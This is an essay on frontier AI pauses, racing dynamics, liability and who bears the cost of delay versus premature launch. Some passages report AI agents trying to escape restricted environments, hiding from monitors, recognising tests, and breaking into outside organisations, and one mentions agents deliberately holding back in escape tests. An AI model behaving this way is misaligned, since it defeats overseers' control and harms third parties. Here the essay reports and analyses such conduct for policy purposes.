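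The shares could be too low, because the leads may be shorter than assumed. Amodei said they are "rarely more than" these lengths, but Mathur presents 6 to 12 months as the usual gap with China. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put Chinese firms about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Epoch is right, the gap may be even smaller, at least on the benchmarks it uses.

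A six-week pause may delay the finished model by less than six weeks, because the company can prepare data, test ideas on small models and repair its systems in the meantime, and may then train faster. But repeated waits add up to as much as twelve weeks over the six generations in Häggström's example.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and must have been preparing it during the first. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google claimed the last model ranked first on an index of coding agents.

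These launches are poor evidence that the pauses helped anybody. A company needs months to prepare a frontier model, so Anthropic and Google would probably have released theirs anyway. Nobody knows what each rival would have done without the pauses, so nobody can show that the pauses changed the race. The pauses also overlapped with other companies' security problems, and the effects of the pauses might take a year to appear.

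OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers after its first pause. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by the 11th it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the stock was joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

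Companies choose when to pause, and they will tend to do it when a delay does them little harm. OpenAI had a strong model almost ready for launch, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. A company struggling to keep up might lose far more from the same six weeks, so these cases probably understate how much a pause would hurt a typical developer.

The pauses did have drawbacks besides lost time. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. Its monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president told an interviewer the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during one security drive. These drawbacks belong in D₀, and a company bears them whether or not a rival catches up.

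### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

People who think caution gives competitors the lead usually cite Google. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became the best-known AI product. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff in December that a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's, so Google had to be more conservative.

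The delay outlasted Google's lead, and a rival overtook the company. Google then hurried to present its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a telescope, and Google lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

Google later regained its technical lead. By November 2025 its Gemini 3 model was ahead on many benchmarks, and Altman reportedly declared a "code red" at OpenAI, the phrase people had used for Google's reaction to ChatGPT three years earlier. ChatGPT still had the larger audience, though, so Google's loss of customers lasted longer than its loss of technical leadership. This case gives a company more reason to worry if its concern is market share rather than the safety of the world.

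It is much less clear that OpenAI was the careless competitor in this argument. ChatGPT invented facts, as LaMDA would have, but caused no catastrophe. Its success did start a commercial race, which may have been the most harmful effect of OpenAI overtaking Google. Google also had a commercial motive to delay, because it earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that income. Part of the delay that people now blame on caution may have come from this motive.

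Anthropic is a clearer example of caution. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic offered Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made such systems famous. It lost the chance to be first, and holding back delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT about half a year after Claude was trained.

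That loss didn't last either. Four years later, by Amodei's account, Anthropic was several months ahead of its rivals. A shorter delay, in February 2025, seems to have harmed it even less. Staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons, and Amodei postponed the launch while they spent almost a week testing it. They found it less capable than they had feared. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Amodei called the decision "painful" because rivals were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a large investment round.

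Both companies survived, and both could raise or earn enough money to catch up. A start-up that waited six months in 2022 and then ran out of money would not be cited in this argument. The two cases show that a rich developer can recover from losing its lead, but not how often developers do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models how much safety teams would choose when competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level.

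A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing, so it gains e × s × x/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by x, so it loses x/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, which gives

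s = μ / (n × e),

with 1 as the maximum. More teams and more hostility both make the winner less safe. When differences in skill matter more (a larger μ), the winner is safer, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in skill divided by e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to drop its own precautions and overtake. These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

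| | No team knows any team's skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill makes disaster more likely here because teams that know they are evenly matched cut their precautions to almost nothing. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but large leads are uncommon when there are several teams. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open with each other, but it applies only to knowledge of skill. The teams can't make agreements or check each other's precautions, and Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies to make such agreements and checks possible.

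The model gives some support to people who want careful companies to stay ahead, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. But every team in the model has the same values and cuts its precautions only because the others might, so no team is careless by nature. Someone who says a particular rival is worse needs evidence about that rival, because the race alone would make any team cut precautions.

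The model also treats the race as a single contest with one winner and no chance to correct anything afterwards. That may fit a system that could take over the world, but it poorly describes an ordinary launch, where a company can get another chance, as Google did after losing in 2022.

A newer model, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that The New Indian Express describes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, covers a race between two developers, one ahead and one behind. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. In a third case, both would like to pause but each fears the other would cheat. In a fourth, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

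Those last two cases need different remedies. Inspections help if both sides would prefer to stop, but not if the follower sees the leader's pause as its best chance of winning. In the preprint, such a follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, but not if it gets fewer chips. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* interprets Amodei's September essay as assuming the second case, and criticizes it for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with China.

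The disagreement matters less if America's lead is larger than Amodei thinks. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it is, especially in advancing the frontier rather than following it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety bills American legislators had debated by late 2025 would have slowed developers very little, because they mostly required companies to disclose information. That argument doesn't address concerns about a long pause.

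### When every company believes it

Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and each can spend six weeks on checks that cut its chance of causing a serious accident from 10% to 4%. Each suspects the other will skip the checks.

| | Chance of at least one serious accident | Who gains a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the checks | 7.8% | Neither |
| One does the checks | 13.6% | The company that skips them |
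| Both skip the checks | 19% | Neither |

If both act on their suspicion, neither gains a lead, just as if both had waited, but an accident is more than twice as likely. Each has become the careless competitor the other feared, so each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

Even in this example, the chance of an accident falls from 19% to 13.6% when only one company does the checks. That company's caution makes things worse overall only if losing the lead does more harm than the 5.4-percentage-point reduction prevents. That could happen, for example, if the rival went on to build something far more dangerous that the careful company would have handled better. But the existence of a careless rival doesn't establish this, so it has to be argued for each case.

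Companies have written this reasoning into their own rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points to a clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025 that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are useful, but the clause still lets one company's carelessness lower the standard at another.

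Anthropic made a bigger change when it dropped its promise to pause the training or release of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

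The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the rules, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without help from governments.

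These are serious reasons, and a promise that a company can't keep isn't worth much. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead applies to one company at most, and to none when the race is close, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least caution. Critics had already complained that the policy was weakening. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards without fully defining the fourth, although it had once promised to do so first.

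Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model even though its rivals were at most a few months behind. So a company can slow down without having pledged to. The pledge would have mattered more if Anthropic had wanted to continue. It also gave rivals a reason to expect restraint. Without it, a rival deciding whether to wait has to guess what Anthropic will do.

Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good behaviour. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best for the company in front, although "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi replies that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes its competitors race. Both effects are real, but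 nobody has measured which is larger.

OpenAI's Altman now rejects at least the crudest form of the argument that caution hands the lead to careless rivals. He wrote in September that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He had also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that they may struggle to agree. If they did agree, their relative positions would stay roughly the same, except against any company that refused to join.

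### When should a pause end?

Rivals are more likely to match a pause if they know what would end it. Companies' safety policies usually describe the capabilities that should make them stop, but seldom what would be enough for them to resume. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a halt at its Critical level of capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which is a nearly circular condition.

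OpenAI was fairly open about what it did before it resumed training on 1 October. Its agents had tried to escape from their restricted environments and found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But it didn't say beforehand which results would keep training paused, so outsiders can't tell whether it met a standard or decided it had done enough.

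Rodriguez reports that the people who tested GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A company with no stated conditions for ending a pause can end it because the danger has passed or because a rival has launched something, and the announcement may read the same either way.

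Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the company decides what would satisfy it. Outsiders can't check the schedule, but they have some independent reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. The prospectus didn't specify what would end the delay.

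Conditions for resuming can be simple. Suppose a company promises to resume only after its best agents have made 300 varied attempts to escape from the repaired system and all have failed. If the attempts are independent and the true escape rate is 1% or higher, there is at most about a 5% chance that all 300 would fail. The company would have to repeat the full 300 after each repair, because earlier results are weak evidence about a system that has since changed. It would also have to make sure that the agents weren't deliberately holding back.

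Another possible standard comes from RAND, an American research institute, which has defined five levels of security for model weights according to how capable an attacker each should stop. A company that pauses to protect its weights could name the level it intends to reach and let an outsider confirm that it has done so. Alignment has no comparable scale, so a company would have to list specific results, such as how often a model takes unauthorised actions in a fixed set of tests. OpenAI has begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a step is safe enough, before some training runs. If it published them in advance, other people could see what it thinks would justify going ahead.

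In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, it pauses the related work and tells other developers, which pause similar work too. The developers analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. If every developer took part, none would lose its position by pausing, but a developer outside the scheme could use the time to catch up. American competition law may forbid companies to agree on such limits, which is why Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption.

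## Who pays for each error

In September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The exemption from competition law that Amodei wants would make such suits harder to win. The subscribers know what they pay each month and whom to blame for a delay. Most people who lose from either error know much less about what they lose or who is responsible, and few have any say in the decision.

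| Error | Who loses | When | Can anyone identify them? | Their voice in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | People in Grok's altered images | As soon as Grok posts the image | Some, but many may never learn of it | None |
| First | Organisations that agents broke into | At the break-in, though some heard months later | Yes, from the developer's logs | None |
| First | Volunteers who maintain open-source software | For months, as reports of flaws arrive | Yes | They could ask for slower reports, but only after the model existed |
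| First | Users who acted on a faulty model's answers | Within days | Those who complain | They could stop using it |
| First | The general public, in a catastrophe | Perhaps years later | Not beforehand | Only through governments |
| Opposite | Investors and staff | Almost at once | Yes | Limited votes, and the option to leave |
| Opposite | Customers | During the delay | Mostly | They can complain or switch |
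| Opposite | Patients who needed a treatment sooner | Perhaps years later | Almost never | None |
| Opposite | Smaller developers, if the whole industry slows | Over the following months | Yes | Public objections |

Anthropic's investors have less say than shareholders usually do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single share, given to the company's seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so neither error costs them money. That removes one source of bias, but it also means they need a reason other than money to look after outsiders.

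According to the prospectus, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A company whose database a Claude model broke into would legally count as one of those people. But it would have no vote, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this requirement.

### Right about reversibility, wrong about the launch

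The waiting rule counts everybody's losses. A company that counts only its own can get r exactly right and still make the wrong choice. If it bears a share s of the permanent harm and a share t of the delay cost, it will wait when

s × p × q × (1 − r) × L > t × D.

The earlier launch example shows how this can go wrong in both directions.

| | Company, r = 0.2 | Official, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that waiting avoids | $24m | $3m |
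| Cost of waiting | $10m | $10m |
| Better choice for the public | Wait | Launch |
| Share of the harm (s) | 10% | 60% |
| Share of the delay cost (t) | 80% | 5% |
| Harm avoided, from the decision-maker's position | $2.4m | $1.8m |
| Cost of waiting, from the decision-maker's position | $8m | $0.5m |
| Actual choice | Launch | Wait |
| Expected loss to the public from that choice | $14m | $7m |

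The official's 60% share of the damage represents blame, not a literal payment. People will blame an official who approves a harmful model, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if the official blocks a safe one. Although both decision-makers have classified the launch correctly, the public loses as much as it would if they had misclassified it.

The company's choice depends on the ratio of the two shares. It waits only if waiting avoids at least t/s times as much harm as it causes, which here is eight times. Waiting actually avoids 2.4 times as much, so the company doesn't wait. If s and t were equal, it would choose correctly even if both were only 5%. It would also wait if s rose from 10% to just over one third, or if t fell from 80% to just under 24%, with the other share unchanged.

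The delay share, t, also depends on whether competitors delay too. When one company delays alone, some of its customers move to a rival. That is a loss to the company but mostly not to society, so t can exceed 100%. When every company delays, customers have no better alternative and keep paying. Users then bear most of the loss, and if Nordhaus's 2% figure is roughly right for AI, t is very small. The same company could therefore be too reluctant to delay alone but too willing to accept an industry-wide delay.

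### What waiting costs Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how much of the cost of delay a leading developer bears. The company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes an amended version of the filing. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Many customers would have kept using the previous model if a new one had been late, so a delay wouldn't have cost Anthropic all of that revenue. But they may not wait long. Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026) points out that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending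 at any time.

Anthropic's costs wouldn't fall along with its revenue. Customers mostly pay according to how much they use the models, but by the end of September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895bn, almost all of it on computing. Muppidi and Hirsch note that it can cancel some contracts, such as one with SpaceX from 2027, but must pay for others whether it uses the computers or not. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

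In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96bn and an operating loss of $567m. If a delayed model release had cut revenue by 5% while costs stayed the same, the loss would have been about $1.4bn. The company could easily have survived that loss, because it held about $132bn in cash and investments at the end of June. Still, its managers would have seen the damage within three months and had to explain it to investors.

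In the filing, Anthropic concedes that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That reading is a little too strong, because Anthropic has since announced its pretraining delay without waiting for anyone else.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same document warns investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks, partly because it is harder for investors to sue a company that has warned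 them. The warnings are therefore not estimates of what will probably happen.

Share prices can't do much to discourage the worst outcome either. Zvi remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor who wants to make money can therefore ignore extinction, however likely it is, and consider only the futures in which investors survive. The risk of a smaller disaster that ruined the company but left its investors alive would affect the price.

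### What injured people have recovered

There is little public information about payments to the organisations that AI agents broke into. KTVU lists several of the break-ins, including one by Meta's Muse model during a test, but mentions no compensation. The developers may have paid some victims privately. Anthropic declined to name the three organisations its models had entered, so people whose data was held there have to rely on those organisations to tell them about the break-ins.

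*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven new suits in which users and their families accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm through ChatGPT. These were product liability cases, which treat the chatbot as a defective product. Plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult if the person was already unwell. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several similar suits by families, on terms they didn't disclose.

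The largest known payment went to authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. Lawyers could list the books, and copyright law sets damages for each work without requiring proof of a particular loss. Most victims of AI have neither advantage. A woman whose photograph Grok altered, for example, would find it much harder to put a price on her loss.

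A rough way to estimate s for harm to outsiders is to multiply the share of losses whose victims find out and sue, the share of those claims that succeed, and the share of the loss that a successful claimant recovers. If these are 30%, 50% and 80%, s is 12%. The company in the first example, which would wait only if s exceeded a third, would still launch. If developers had to notify everyone harmed by their systems, and victims sued over 90% of losses, s would rise to 36% and the company would wait. So a duty to notify victims could change what companies launch, even if courts became no more generous. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia weeks after finding the intrusion, which would have met such a duty poorly.

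### Do slowdowns protect the leaders?

Smaller developers say an industry-wide slowdown would hurt them and benefit the leaders. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said a slowdown the companies arranged privately would lock in the advantage of those with the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out rivals can only sell themselves to a leader or close.

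How far this is true depends on what the slowdown limits. If it froze every developer at its current level, Bellamy's institute would remain six months behind. If it applied only to models more capable than today's best, the institute could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their lead. Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds and Amodei's waiting period for much more capable models would work more like the second kind. But rules written with the leading companies' help might well become less favourable to everyone else.

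Small firms have better reason to worry about compliance costs. A testing programme that cost $20m a quarter would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but 40% of the revenue of a firm with quarterly sales of $50m. Legislators can partly address this by exempting small developers. California's SB 53 requires pre-release risk reports only from developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.

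The leaders have a commercial reason to want a pause. Yeni Şafak reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Competitors a few months behind are partly responsible for this pressure. But a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old would also suffer if it couldn't release new ones, so self-interest doesn't clearly favour a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suggested a test of the leaders' sincerity. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that if their unreleased models are dangerous, they should stop building them without asking for special regulation in return. That would be convincing evidence of good faith, but it would also put a company in the position where t is highest, because its customers could switch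 to rivals that hadn't stopped.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers filed their suit in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed class of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies largely reached their agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and his rivals endorsed it. They claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that in the complaint they trace the coordination to the statement that AI employees signed in July.

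The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but say Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they object to competitors deciding the matter among themselves, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

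These September reports describe a complaint whose claims no court had yet tested. Public endorsements of an essay are fairly weak evidence of a deal to hold back products, and the companies have not behaved much like a cartel since then. Google, for example, launched products in the autumn. Private messages between the companies, if any exist, would be more informative.

If a slowdown makes a $20-a-month service worth 5% less for a year, each subscriber loses $12. Nobody would go to court over that alone, but 50 million subscribers would together lose $600m. American antitrust law triples damages, so the companies could owe $1.8bn. In the cost-share rule, the threat of such a payment raises t for companies that agree to wait, possibly above 100%, but not for a company that waits by itself. If the plaintiffs won, they would discourage joint pauses, in which no participant loses its position,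 and leave companies with solo pauses, which benefit rivals.

### Pricing both errors in medicine

Drug regulators have dealt with the same two errors for decades. If they approve a drug that doesn't work, patients suffer its side effects without any benefit. If they reject or delay one that works, patients go without a useful treatment. Patients harmed by a bad approval can appear on television, while nobody can say exactly who was harmed by a rejection or delay, so regulators have long had a reason to be too strict.

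*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, examines how strict the US Food and Drug Administration should be when approving drugs. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that has no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A looser standard would let more useless drugs through but reject fewer good ones. The researchers used US data on how much each disease shortens and worsens lives to estimate the harm from both mistakes, then calculated the standard that would minimize the total harm.

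They estimated the best standard at roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and at a little over 1% for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator examines 200 drugs, half of them effective. The trials are large enough for 80% of the effective drugs to pass the strict standard.

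| | Strict standard (2.5%) | Loose standard (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 2.5 | 25 |
| Effective drugs that fail | 20 | 2 |
| Total harm if losing an effective drug is five times as bad | 102.5 | 35 |
| Total harm if approving a useless drug is five times as bad | 32.5 | 127 |

A regulator with one standard for all drugs would make both errors, and so would an AI company that gave every launch the same review. The study supports spending more time on a model that could help somebody make a virus than on one that might be slightly rude, but it doesn't show how much more. Isakov and her colleagues had good data on how many people each disease kills, and nobody has comparable data on AI disasters.

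In medicine, the patients a bad drug might harm mostly have the same illness as those a good one might help, so they can reasonably weigh the two errors for themselves. With AI, the customer who wants a model this month and the stranger whose data it exposes may have nothing in common, and even if the customer gains more than the stranger loses, that doesn't compensate the stranger.

### What liability can reach

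Making companies pay for the harm they cause is the most direct way to raise s. It works best for moderate harms with identifiable victims. A company can't pay more than it has, which limits s when the harm is very large. Anthropic's cash at the end of June plus the $81bn it raised in November comes to about $213bn, so suppose it could pay $200bn. Even if every victim sued and won, s couldn't exceed 10% for a disaster that did $2,000bn of damage, or 1% for one that did ten times as much. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Because of it, liability is weakest where treating an irreversible decision as reversible would do the most harm.

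Insurance could help in principle. If an AI company had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50bn of damage, an insurer would have to charge it at least $50m a year. A more careful company with half the risk could pay $25m, and the saving would give its managers a reason to be careful before anything went wrong. This works only if insurers can judge which companies are careful and can pay the claim if they judge wrongly.

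Neither is likely soon. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that the company also warns that cover for some AI liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at any price. Insurers have also been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. They may make those businesses more careful about which models they adopt, but they may also leave victims with no insurer to pay their claims.

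### Auditors and evaluators

Outside evaluators can improve the decision by finding faults that the company's own tests miss, which raises q. Their records can also help a victim show that the company knew about a danger, which raises s. If the evaluators publish their findings, people with no vote at the company at least learn about the danger while there is still time to object.

Evaluators could also lower s. According to Asianet Newsable, the investor Gavin Baker thinks they may become important in limiting AI companies' future liability. A court might, for example, treat a favourable audit as evidence that the company took reasonable care. If that halved the damages of a company with s = 36%, its share would fall to 18%. Suppose the evaluators also raised the chance of finding a fault from 60% to 90%. Waiting would then avoid $36m of expected harm in the r = 0.2 example, but the company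 would bear only about $6.5m of that harm. Since the delay would cost it $8m, it would launch, even though the tests had improved and waiting would be better for the public. Legislators could prevent this by making the protection depend on the company following the evaluators' advice.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. An auditor whom the company can replace bears some of the cost of delay, because it may lose the contract if it recommends too many delays. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. An evaluator with a fixed term and public funding would be more independent, but could end up in the same position as the official with t = 5%, who is blamed for disasters and never for delays.

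### Harm that never reaches a customer

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different objection to liability. If companies have to pay for the harm their public models do, they may hold those models back while still using them internally. The post argues that liability would have little effect on internal use, which doesn't cause direct harm.

Internal use is valuable enough for companies to continue it. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April, the monthly value of Claude use by Anthropic's staff, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded what the company spends on employees, excluding shares. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic also told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, which it believes continuously accelerates development. A company that delayed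 a public launch for fear of lawsuits would still get this benefit. In effect, liability would raise s for the launch but leave it close to zero for the research.

The objection goes slightly too far, since the agents in the 2026 break-ins harmed outside organisations directly before any launch. Courts could make developers pay for that kind of harm wherever it starts. But nobody can sue over a hidden flaw that one model passes on to its successor until the flaw hurts someone. Even then, lawyers would have to trace it back through several generations of models, and Anthropic warns investors that such inherited flaws could be difficult to detect.

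Amodei proposes a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for research. This doesn't depend on anyone proving harm, and it changes the decision directly instead of trying to correct s. Developers have a strong reason to resist it, though, because the speed gained from internal use mainly benefits them, so they would bear most of the loss from giving it up.
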